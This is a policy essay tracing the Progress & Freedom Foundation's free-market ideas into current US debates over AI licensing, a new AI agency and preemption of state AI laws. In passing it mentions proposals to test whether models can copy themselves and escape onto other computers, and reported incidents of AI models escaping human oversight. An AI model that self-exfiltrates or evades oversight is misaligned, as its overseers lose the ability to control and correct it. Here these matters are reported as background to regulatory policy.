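# The Progress & Freedom Foundation's Legacy in AI Policy: Precaution, Licensing and Federal Preemption

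## What the Progress & Freedom Foundation proposed, and how its ideas outlived it

The Progress & Freedom Foundation (PFF) was a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studied the internet and telecommunications from a free-market standpoint. It opened in 1993 and closed in 2010, years before Congress had any bills on large AI models. PFF still matters to AI policy mostly because of its last president, Adam Thierer. He became the best-known advocate of letting companies release new technology without first asking the government, and he now applies that view to AI. American lawmakers are arguing over whether AI developers should need a government licence and whether federal law should override state AI laws. PFF's writers worked through similar questions about telephone and cable companies.

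When Thierer announced PFF's closing on the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog on technology policy, he described the foundation's mission as studying the digital revolution and arguing for limited government, free markets, property rights and individual sovereignty. PFF published papers, filed court briefs and regulatory comments, and held an annual summit for officials and scholars in Aspen, Colorado.

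Media and communications companies paid for part of this. Moore (1995), in *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age*, a hostile essay on PFF, quoted a list of donors from *The Nation*: AT&T, BellSouth, Turner Broadcasting and Cox Cable, along with conservative foundations, drug companies and *Wired* magazine. Moore also quoted the reporter Brock Meeks, who found that PFF had spent $483,000 on a college course taught by Newt Gingrich, who became the Republican Speaker of the House in 1995. By Meeks's count, PFF raised $611,000 in the year to March 1994 and another $1.07 million in the rest of 1994, as a Republican victory in Congress came to look likely. The government regulated the prices of several donors, and PFF's main early proposal was to end that kind of regulation. This is a reason to ask who would have gained from the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

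On 30 September 2010, Thierer announced that PFF was ceasing operations at once, after "5 presidents in 5 years" and a steady fall in backing. Eggerton's *Progress and Freedom Foundation Closes Doors* quoted him that afternoon as saying, "We can't be a think tank without somebody paying the bills." The staff had recently shrunk to six.

### The basic terms

Permissionless innovation is the view that the law should allow new technologies by default, without prior approval, unless someone shows a serious harm. The precautionary principle is the view that government may restrict a technology until its makers show it to be safe, even when the evidence of harm is incomplete. The two views differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) wrote that permissionless innovation treats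 a new product as innocent until proven guilty, while the precautionary principle does the reverse. Licensing, which requires government approval before a product is developed or released, is about the plainest legal form of precaution.

Thierer accepted in R Street's *Weekend Interview* that there are better grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Read literally, this exception is narrow, because a harm must meet all five conditions.

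In practice, permissionless innovation usually comes with harm-based regulation, which responds to demonstrated harms, mostly after the fact and through existing law such as consumer protection statutes and ordinary lawsuits. This requires some agreement about what a harm is. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk he posted on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer conceded that "technological harm" has no widely shared definition and counted this as a problem for both camps. It is probably a bigger problem for his own, since under a harm-based approach little happens until a court or an agency decides that harm has occurred.

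Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, is logically separate from how strict regulation should be. Congress could preempt state law with a strict federal licensing scheme as easily as with a loose one. PFF wanted both preemption and light regulation, so it is easy to forget that a person can favour one without the other.

The phrase "permissionless innovation" did not come from PFF. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Internet Society, in CircleID's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), credited it to Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet. Manne (2014) also credited Cerf in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, relying on an informant he didn't name. Thierer takes no credit for the phrase and could not find out who used it first, but he notes that some people trace it to the Navy computer scientist Grace Hopper,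 who liked to say that forgiveness is easier to get than permission.

Cerf certainly used the phrase in 2009, but he used it to support new regulation. In *FCC Net Neutrality Letter*, he wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting, in support of net neutrality rules, which would stop internet providers from discriminating among the services that travel over their lines. He wanted a government rule so that a start-up would never have to ask an internet provider for permission. Manne, who thinks government permission is the real problem, admitted that this made his own version the "bastardized" one, but kept it anyway. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* appeared in 2014, four years after PFF closed, and settled the anti-regulatory meaning that people in AI policy now take for granted.

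### The 1994 "Magna Carta"

PFF's most famous text came out in August 1994. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994), in *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, usually known by its subtitle, *A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, declared that knowledge was replacing land and factories as the main source of wealth, and that the laws of the industrial age had to go. The four people on the title page were the technology analyst Esther Dyson, the writer George Gilder, the former White House science adviser George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. (How much of it they wrote is uncertain. Moore passed on a claim that a PFF staff member, Frank Gregorsky, had drafted it.)

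Despite the grand language, the economic argument is fairly ordinary. Under price-and-entry regulation, governments had long set what telephone and cable companies could charge and decided who could enter the market. Dyson and colleagues granted that this makes sense for a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. The company accepts price control and in return gets the territory to itself. But they thought technology was ending these monopolies. Fax machines and overnight couriers were competing with the Post Office, cable and satellite with broadcast television, and wireless with the local telephone company. Once several firms can compete, this regulation does harm, because the entry rules keep newcomers out and the protected incumbent has no reason to improve.

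Their remedy was antitrust law, which punishes firms for anticompetitive conduct and otherwise leaves them alone. They wanted it to replace federal, state and local price-and-entry regulation "as rapidly as possible". Congress should enact the change immediately, they argued, but give investors time to adjust before it took effect. They opposed half measures, comparing the switch from regulation to competition to switching the side of the road on which people drive.

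The manifesto's admirers and opponents both tend to overlook one of its caveats. Dyson and colleagues wrote that it was not enough to "get the government out of the way", since there were real antitrust issues to settle and "no sensible framework exists today for addressing them". They expected government to end up much smaller, perhaps by half, but thought the transition would take more government activity than the country had seen since the New Deal. The plan relied on antitrust to do the work that regulators had done, so the lack of a framework left a central part of it unresolved.

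Richard Moore, an American writer living in Ireland, criticized that gap in 1995. The manifesto also asked regulators to let cable and telephone companies collaborate on a joint network. Moore argued that, taken together, these positions made it an obvious business move for the rich telephone companies to buy the cable companies. One company in each region would then own every wire into the home and could charge as much as customers would pay, and Moore expected antitrust enforcers to do little about it. On this reading, the manifesto's talk of individual freedom disguised an effort to free conglomerates from constraints.

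Moore overstated parts of this. He complained that the manifesto had nothing about individual freedoms, but Dyson and colleagues objected to government-mandated surveillance chips in computers and to official influence over political broadcasting. By 2005, cable and telephone companies were competing with each other to sell voice, video and internet service, and had not simply merged into regional monopolies. But his worry about concentration was reasonable, and PFF's own experts conceded a version of it when they drafted a statute.

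### The Digital Age Communications Act

That statute was the Digital Age Communications Act, or DACA, a PFF project of 2005 and 2006 to replace the framework of the Communications Act of 1934. It can be read as an attempt to supply the missing antitrust framework. Randolph May, who directed communications policy studies at PFF, and James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, chaired the working group on regulation. They explained the group's plan in *A Proposal for a New Digital Age Communications Act*.

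May and Speta objected that existing law regulated services according to their labels. For several years, broadband from a cable company counted as an "information service", which the FCC left mostly alone, while nearly identical broadband from a telephone company counted as a "telecommunications service", subject to rate regulation and duties to serve rivals. Companies could sometimes change their legal treatment by adding a feature. May and Speta wanted regulation to depend on market power instead.

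If a broadband company slowed down a rival's internet phone service, the FCC under DACA would presume that economic regulation was unnecessary unless the company seemed likely to abuse its market power in a way that put consumers at "substantial and non-transitory" risk. The FCC would judge the company's conduct by whether it was an unfair method of competition, a phrase from the Federal Trade Commission Act that has been used in decades of antitrust cases. DACA would drop the older tests in communications law, such as whether something served "the public interest", because May and Speta thought those tests let the agency do nearly anything.

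The rival would then file a complaint, and the FCC would decide that case on its facts, after the conduct had happened, and could award damages. May and Speta preferred this to writing rules in advance because a general rule binds companies that have done nothing wrong, may deter harmless business plans, and gives lobbies a chance to trade favours in a single large proceeding.

If the FCC wanted to go further and forbid all broadband companies from slowing down rivals, it would need a rule, which would be much harder to justify. The agency would have to find by "clear and convincing evidence", a tougher standard than more-likely-than-not, that the rule was necessary. It would have to find that competition was not protecting consumers well enough, and that the injury was substantial and consumers could not avoid it. It would also have to consider how the rule might affect competition.

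Any rule the FCC adopted would lapse after five years unless the agency held a new proceeding and made the clear-and-convincing showing again on current evidence. May and Speta wanted to stop old rules from surviving by inertia, which is a real problem. But a rule that works well removes the evidence of the harm it prevents, which may make it harder to renew.

The net neutrality rules that Cerf asked for in 2009 would have had to meet this standard, and the disagreement was largely factual. May and Speta believed that the "long-predicted era of convergence and competition" had arrived. Benton's *Vint Cerf, early Web technologists show support for Network Neutrality* quotes Cerf and his co-signers telling the FCC that Americans had "inadequate choices" of internet provider, too few for competition alone to discipline the market. If Cerf was right, DACA started from the wrong presumption.

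#### Why they kept the regulator

May and Speta considered abolishing the FCC, which would have been the obvious next step given how strongly they favored antitrust. They saw the appeal of moving communications to the Federal Trade Commission, which covers the whole economy and would turn to other work if communications markets didn't need its attention. They admitted that an agency responsible for a single industry may keep regulating to preserve its own mission.

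They still kept the FCC, but in a much weaker form. One reason was expertise, since judges depend on what the two sides present and are poorly placed to investigate a fast-changing technical business. Another was uniformity, since antitrust cases move slowly through trial and appeal courts, perhaps in several jurisdictions, before producing one national answer. They also cited the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*, in which the justices doubted that an antitrust court could supervise detailed network-sharing obligations day to day.

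Interconnection, the linking of one company's network to another's, got a looser standard for related reasons. May and Speta expected that in some markets only a few companies would have their own lines, and such a company can profit by refusing to connect with a rival even when the public loses. Moore had the same worry, which May and Speta stated more carefully. PFF's most detailed regulatory plan therefore included a specialist agency with investigators, technologists and the power to award damages. That is in slight tension with Thierer's opposition to a new agency for AI, though keeping an existing agency under tight limits is not the same as founding one.

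#### What was left to the states

May and Speta set federal-state questions aside. Dixon and Weiser (2006) took them up for the project in *A Digital Age Communications Act Paradigm for Federal-State Relations*. (Philip Weiser, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, later became that state's attorney general.) They proposed a single federal framework that would confine state and local authorities. The one real exception was that states could keep a regulated rate for basic local telephone service, which had "political and practical appeal". Within the federal framework, state agencies would help carry out federal policy, with the most freedom in consumer protection, where Dixon and Weiser thought federal competence was comparatively weakest. Some members of the working group accepted this cooperative model only in part.

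Senator Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, turned the project into a bill. The section-by-section summary of *The Digital Age Communications Act* repeats May and Speta's presumption against economic regulation almost word for word, along with the clear-and-convincing standard and the five-year sunset. Its title on federal and state powers includes a finding that many jurisdictions enforcing different laws may produce "inconsistent, unpredictable, and onerous rules", a complaint that has recurred in the dispute over state AI laws.

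Section 407 of the bill would have superseded any provision of state law relating to communications services. The FCC alone would have made the rules, though it could have delegated enforcement to a willing state. The states would have kept their power over unfair or deceptive practices that hurt consumers, over public safety and homeland security, and over public rights of way, such as the streets under which companies lay cable. They could also have continued to regulate some basic telephone rates and run their own subsidy programmes for telephone service, within federal principles. These exceptions were meaningful, because "unfair or deceptive" is a broad term that an energetic state attorney general could have applied to many practices.

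The bill would also have replaced the state law it preempted with a federal regulator that could hear complaints and order payment. It did not pass, so nobody knows how the design would have worked.

### The people, and a different model

The best-documented link between PFF and the present is its staff, who went on to other institutions. Thierer joined PFF in 2005 from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, according to Cato Unbound's *Adam Thierer*. He was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, from 2010 to 2022, according to its *Adam Thierer* profile, and then moved to R Street. Kent Lassman, who previously worked at PFF, has run the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, since 2016, according to its *Kent Lassman* page. Berin Szóka directed PFF's Center for Internet Freedom before founding the think tank TechFreedom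 in 2010, according to Lawfare's *Berin Szóka*. Scott Wallsten, once PFF's director of communications policy studies, is now president of the Technology Policy Institute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scott Wallsten*.

It is unclear how much these careers prove about PFF's influence. Thierer joined PFF eleven years after the Magna Carta, from a similar job at Cato, and May and Speta do not list him among the members of their working group. PFF may have brought together people who already held these views as much as it taught people to hold them. Thierer, then PFF's departing president, wrote in 2010 that it had helped to inspire many of the dozens of market-oriented technology groups that existed at the time. This is plausible, but his position gave him a reason to credit PFF.

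Thierer takes his model for AI policy from the Clinton White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a strategy paper published in July 1997. It set out five principles: the private sector should lead; governments should avoid undue restrictions; any legal environment should be predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple; governments should recognise what is unusual about the internet; and they should promote electronic commerce globally. In a 2023 paper, Thierer reproduces these principles and argues that they can guide AI as well. The choice is shrewd for someone in his position, because a Democratic administration wrote the principles and a very large industry grew up afterwards, though it is harder to show that they caused the growth.

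PFF probably has a connection here too. R Street's 2024 essay *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* celebrates a 1999 speech in Aspen by Ira Magaziner, who had helped write the Framework. It describes the event as an earlier incarnation of the Technology Policy Institute's Aspen Forum. The host was probably PFF, which held an annual Aspen Summit, though the essay does not name it. But the Framework was the administration's own document, and hosting a speech by one of its writers would not show that PFF had shaped it.

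The Framework also gave government a larger role than its reputation suggests. Where intervention was necessary, the White House wanted it to ensure competition, protect privacy and intellectual property, prevent fraud and foster transparency. Thierer's summary of the third principle omits this list. The Framework was fairly mild on the states. The full text, reprinted with notes in Reagle (1997), *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*, calls for consistent principles across state and national borders, but it also says that states may help build the legal environment. On internet taxes, it calls for state and local governments to cooperate on a uniform approach. The R Street essay, applying the same principles to AI, calls on Congress to preempt conflicting and costly state and local rules.

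## The case against AI licensing and a new AI agency

Thierer's opposition to AI licensing starts from a theory of safety older than PFF, which the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try something new without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm. He argued that people mostly learn what is dangerous by using things and noticing what goes wrong, so forbidding trials prevents this learning.

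Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. Anticipation works well when the authority knows both what is coming and what to do about it. He thought this was rare with new technology, and that money spent guarding against the wrong danger would not be available to deal with the one that did appear. He also wanted to count the safety lost when a technology is forbidden. If regulators keep a good drug off the market, nobody suffers its side effects, but the patients it would have saved still die, and they are much harder to identify than patients harmed by a drug on the market.

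Licensing is easier to reconcile with this theory than Thierer tends to allow. A clinical trial is also trial and error, on a few thousand volunteers before millions of people take the drug. So the disagreement is partly about how much anyone can learn before release, and who decides when they have learned enough. The theory also assumes that society can survive and correct its errors, which people worried about catastrophic risk doubt.

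Thierer also offered an explanation of why people demand precaution. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) describes a recurring pattern in which a new medium appears, the public becomes alarmed (often about children), and politicians, journalists and interest groups exaggerate the threat because they gain from it. While at PFF in 2007, during one such scare about sexual predators on MySpace, he had written against compulsory age checks for social networks. His book *Permissionless Innovation* combined this explanation with Wildavsky's theory. He argued that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never arrive, so they should rely first on education, social norms, industry codes and the courts.

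The technopanic thesis is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't establish whether a particular fear is justified. People worried too much about comic books, but they also worried too little about asbestos, and a history that includes only false alarms will make any new alarm look false. The thesis also fits AI awkwardly because some of the alarm comes from the people building the technology. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the big AI companies themselves admit that they may not be able to control their increasingly powerful models. Thierer could answer that executives have their own reasons to say this, such as wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

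### The "FDA for algorithms" essay

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would form an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release. Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded soon afterwards in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Proposals for something similar in AI go back to at least 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

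The best-known academic case for licensing from that period is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that frontier models pose three problems for ordinary regulation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly to people who will misuse them. It proposes safety standards and reporting duties, with a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, as a stronger way to enforce the standards. In the passage that AI Now reprints, the paper notes that governments already require licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

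Thierer and Chilson's most persuasive objection is that "AI" is too broad a category for one agency. AI is a general-purpose form of computation, and its risks in policing have little in common with its risks in music. Engineers could share technical knowledge across these fields, but the agencies that handle cars and medical devices already have the judgement needed to regulate them. A single agency covering every use of AI would therefore become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

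This argument works well against an agency for all of AI. Altman and Anderljung et al. wanted something narrower, with a threshold that a music recommender would never reach. Altman proposed testing, among other things, whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. No existing agency is an obvious choice to run that test, because the ability isn't specific to transport, medicine or any other sector. Thierer and Chilson concede that there may be "some advantage" in gathering technical expertise in one place, and such expertise is most of what testing frontier models requires.

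They also object that licensing would cause delays. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal audits would be out of date before they were finished. Each required sign-off would also give opponents of AI another chance to stop a product, and developers might move abroad. AI Now sees the delay as the main benefit, because it makes companies check their systems for harm, and for whether they work at all, before release. The FDA's most famous success was a delay of this kind. In 1960 and 1961, its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data on thalidomide, a sedative that was meanwhile causing severe birth defects in Europe. Wildavsky's followers would reply that useful drugs were delayed too, and that those delays are far less well remembered.

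Whether licensing is workable depends largely on which changes to a model require a new approval. Thierer and Chilson are right that the scheme would be unworkable if every weekly update needed one. If only major new frontier models do, the delay affects a few releases by a few companies and is easier to defend.

A more serious difficulty is that the regulator may not know what to test. A drug trial measures a defined outcome in patients with a defined illness. Thierer and Chilson argue that an AI audit has no such fixed target, because it involves trade-offs between values, such as privacy and accuracy, that science cannot rank. That seems truer of fairness audits than of a test for whether a model can copy itself. But even on safety, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed that favours oversight, concedes that testers "still can't say when we've tested enough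 to call a system safe". It proposes that government license private verifiers to attract money and talent to the problem. AI Now similarly worries about "check-box certification", in which a company gets its certificate without anyone learning much about the product.

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Thierer and Chilson think agencies that write rules for a single industry are the most vulnerable, partly because the agency and the established companies both dislike disruption. Companies that help design the first rules can also raise their rivals' costs. Altman's testimony made this look plausible, and AI Now, which has little sympathy for the industry, also lists capture among the risks of an FDA-style system.

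The companies' conduct since 2023 only partly fits the theory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift from OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing to an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, another leading developer, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and arguably likely to make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A company trying to keep rivals out with an expensive licence would probably have drafted something stricter. The episode does support a broader worry that leading developers will try to shape whatever rules they face, but that worry also applies to light-touch regulation, because companies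 can capture a legislature even if there is no agency.

Thierer and Chilson argue that if code is speech then algorithms are speech too, and that mandatory audits would let politicians meddle with the platforms that run on them. American courts are hostile to laws that make speakers ask permission in advance, but the courts that have treated code as speech still allow some regulation of it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Testing whether a model can break into a power station looks fairly similar to that order. But a careless licensing law could also allow tests of whether a model's political answers are balanced, which look much more like what Thierer and Chilson fear.

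They also expect a new agency to favour today's leading companies over open-source developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, while a developer who posts a model for anyone to download can do neither. Anderljung and colleagues conclude from the same fact that the check has to come before release. Licensing probably would restrict open release of the most capable models. Whether that is a drawback or the purpose of licensing depends on how dangerous the models are, which can't be determined from the arguments about speech and competition.

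### A hiring tool, from injury to remedy

Finally, Thierer and Chilson argue that the United States already has plenty of government to oversee AI. They count 2.1 million civilian federal workers and 50 independent commissions, and note that several agencies can recall unsafe products while the FTC and state offices police unfair and deceptive practices. The country has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. The headcount proves little, because it doesn't show whether any of those workers can address a given harm. Employment discrimination is a good test case because the law is old and the harm is familiar.

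In spring 2020 a woman applied for a job with iTutorGroup, a company that hired people to teach English online, and its software rejected her. She applied again with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, investigated her complaint and sued in May 2022 under a 1967 age discrimination law. It alleged that the company had set its software to reject women of 55 or older and men of 60 or older, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified Americans as a result. In August 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 and adopt new anti-discrimination policies, without admitting to breaking the law.

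Harm-based regulation did fairly well here. Nobody needed an AI statute or had to decide whether an age filter counts as AI, and the case showed other employers that software is no defence. Licensing the software might well have missed the problem, since the EEOC's complaint was about how the employer had set it up. But the process took about three years and yielded at most $1,825 per applicant, and it began only because one applicant thought to reapply with a different date of birth.

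Most biased hiring software would be harder to catch. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its screening tools. He couldn't see how the tools had scored him, and the employers, not Workday, had made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join. More than two years after he sued, no court had decided whether the tools discriminated.

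Existing law also depends on officials who are willing to enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern neutral-looking practices that hurt one group more than another, the form algorithmic discrimination would usually take. Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still sue, but they have to find the evidence themselves. This problem undercuts Thierer and Chilson's confidence in existing agencies more than it supports creating a new one, because a licensing agency would be open to the same political change.

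### Whether PFF's reasons for a regulator apply to AI

May and Speta shared many of Thierer's premises but kept the FCC in PFF's Digital Age Communications Act for reasons of expertise, speed and uniformity. Thierer's arguments against an AI agency only partly address those reasons.

The 2023 essay answers the argument about expertise well for AI in general but poorly for frontier models. It has hardly any answer to the arguments about speed and uniformity, and the Workday case shows the sort of delay May and Speta had in mind. Thierer and Chilson also don't discuss whether tight limits on rulemaking, like those in PFF's plan, would make an AI agency acceptable.

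PFF's plan gives little support to licensing. An AI agency based on it would mostly judge complaints after the fact and wouldn't approve models in advance. Someone can therefore consistently accept PFF's reasons for having a regulator and reject licensing.

Thierer and Chilson leave some room for this. They want officials to look for serious risks that neither norms nor existing agencies handle, and then to strengthen an agency with relevant experience before creating a new one. The Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Giving it more power would fit their procedure if frontier models pose a serious risk that norms and other agencies don't handle. In 2023 they seemed to doubt this, referring to "so-called existential risks".

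### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have since proposed requiring prior approval. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced AI systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

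A year later, Thierer's opposition to new AI agencies had official support. On 1 and 2 September 2026, according to the trade outlet Forkast, all the G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that went far beyond licensing. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to the Sanders office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

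*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would not let any developer get a licence for superintelligence, so its definition of the term determines which systems are banned. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a low bar for superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the bill's announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president thought the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The ban could therefore arguably have covered a product already on sale.

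Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to prison terms of up to 20 years, a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a pause with no fixed end. Their strongest objection is to the pause. It would last until a department that doesn't exist had written its rules, so every bureaucratic delay would prolong it. This is the 2023 argument about veto points, which is stronger against the pause than it was against licensing.

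Other parts of the attack are weaker. Thierer and Thielman argue that restricting AI contradicts Sanders's earlier plans to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits. A pause would shrink those profits, but someone can consistently want a public share of today's industry and oppose superintelligence. They also suggest that the real purpose may be government control for its own sake, but offer no evidence beyond the bills themselves. They cite a projected $10.3 trillion of AI investment between 2025 and 2032, which indicates how expensive a pause might be but not how large the danger is. ITIF (2026), another technology think tank, opposed the bill on similar economic grounds, pointing to the medical and scientific advances a ban would put at risk.

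Some groups also pushed for something between a ban and the status quo. In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding safety standards written by government and mandatory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents of AI models escaping human oversight, and argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

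*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act clearly requires a licence.

| Bill | Approval needed before release? | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
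| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Yes | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft) | No full licensing regime, but models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan; revised version) | No, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

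A licence and a power to block differ mostly in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a licence the model stays off the market, while under a blocking power the company can release it. This makes the FRONTIER Act much closer to permissionless innovation than the MONITOR Act, even though both could stop a dangerous model. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan in July, also let the government suspend a model, and the market-friendly Foundation for American Innovation still called it unusually promising.

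The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Its sponsors describe it as a set of safety requirements with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", which sounds milder than licensing (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The power to limit that pace would go further than a drug regulator's power over whether a company may sell a product, because it would apply while the product was still being developed. Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim considers its biggest problem given the pace of AI. The delay also suggests that Thierer and Chilson were right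 to worry about slow government, though the bill's supporters would take it as a reason to start sooner.

As of 4 December, R Street does not appear to have responded publicly to any of the three bills in their current form. That isn't surprising, since the SAFE AI Act's text came out on 2 December and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to Targeted News Service. The 2023 essay's objections would apply to all three bills to some degree. Even the FRONTIER Act relies on outside evaluation, and Thierer and Chilson accepted audits as a voluntary practice but opposed making them a formal regulatory process.

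The closest thing to a reply comes from Thierer's former employer, the Cato Institute. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written before the latest drafts, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a presidential veto to push Congress towards light-touch rules. Londono may overestimate the administration's commitment to such rules. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing requirement in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does, and report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

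Thierer would also object that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) called on Congress to act promptly on a clear national framework for AI.

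## The case for overriding state AI laws, and the fight over it

The national framework that Thierer wanted grew out of his May 2024 proposal for a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation. Colorado Governor Jared Polis had signed the first broad state AI law twelve days earlier. Lichfield (2025) quotes the proposal's four parts in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*. Congress would block any new general-purpose AI agency, forbid new licensing schemes, block open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempt confusing state and local rules that interfere with a national market. Thierer (2024) presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the week after he proposed it.

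Thierer (2025) would have preferred comprehensive preemption, but conceded in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that its scope was legally difficult and politically contentious, and that Congress might not agree on it. He argued that a pause would postpone that dispute while small firms and open-source developers could grow and officials could find out which problems deserved new rules. Existing law would still apply to AI.

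Thierer cited two precedents, a 1998 ban on special state and local taxes on the internet and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from burdening commercial human spaceflight. Both began as temporary measures, but Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016 and has extended the spaceflight provision several times, now until 2028. So a state asked to give up its power for a few years could reasonably expect to wait longer.

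### The interstate commerce argument

Companies usually sell the same AI model in every state, and the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee in September that Congress should use this power before state rules split the market. He wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier models outright, arguing that the effects spill over state borders and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He also wanted to stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias.

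Courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, but they rarely do. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Congress, however, can preempt a state law without showing that the law is unconstitutional.

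Thierer thinks differing state laws hurt small firms most. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because someone has to read each law and document the product whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. He notes that state bills define "high-risk" uses, "consequential decisions" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. His argument about small firms is fair for laws like Colorado's, which covered many ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions. It is weaker for laws on frontier models, which few small firms build. California's frontier law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

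He also complains that California and New York are so large that companies will follow their rules everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork. If every company adopts the strictest state's rule nationwide, the country has one standard in practice. It is reasonable to object that voters in the other states had no say in that standard, but that is a separate objection about who makes the rules.

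### The evidence on bills and costs

Thierer's main evidence for a patchwork of state laws is the number of bills. Legislators introduced more than 900 AI-related bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. By September he counted more than 1,000, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. The counts show that legislators are interested, but a company has to obey only the laws that pass and apply to it. A list of state laws that a company can't obey at the same time would be better evidence, but Thierer mostly points to inconsistent definitions.

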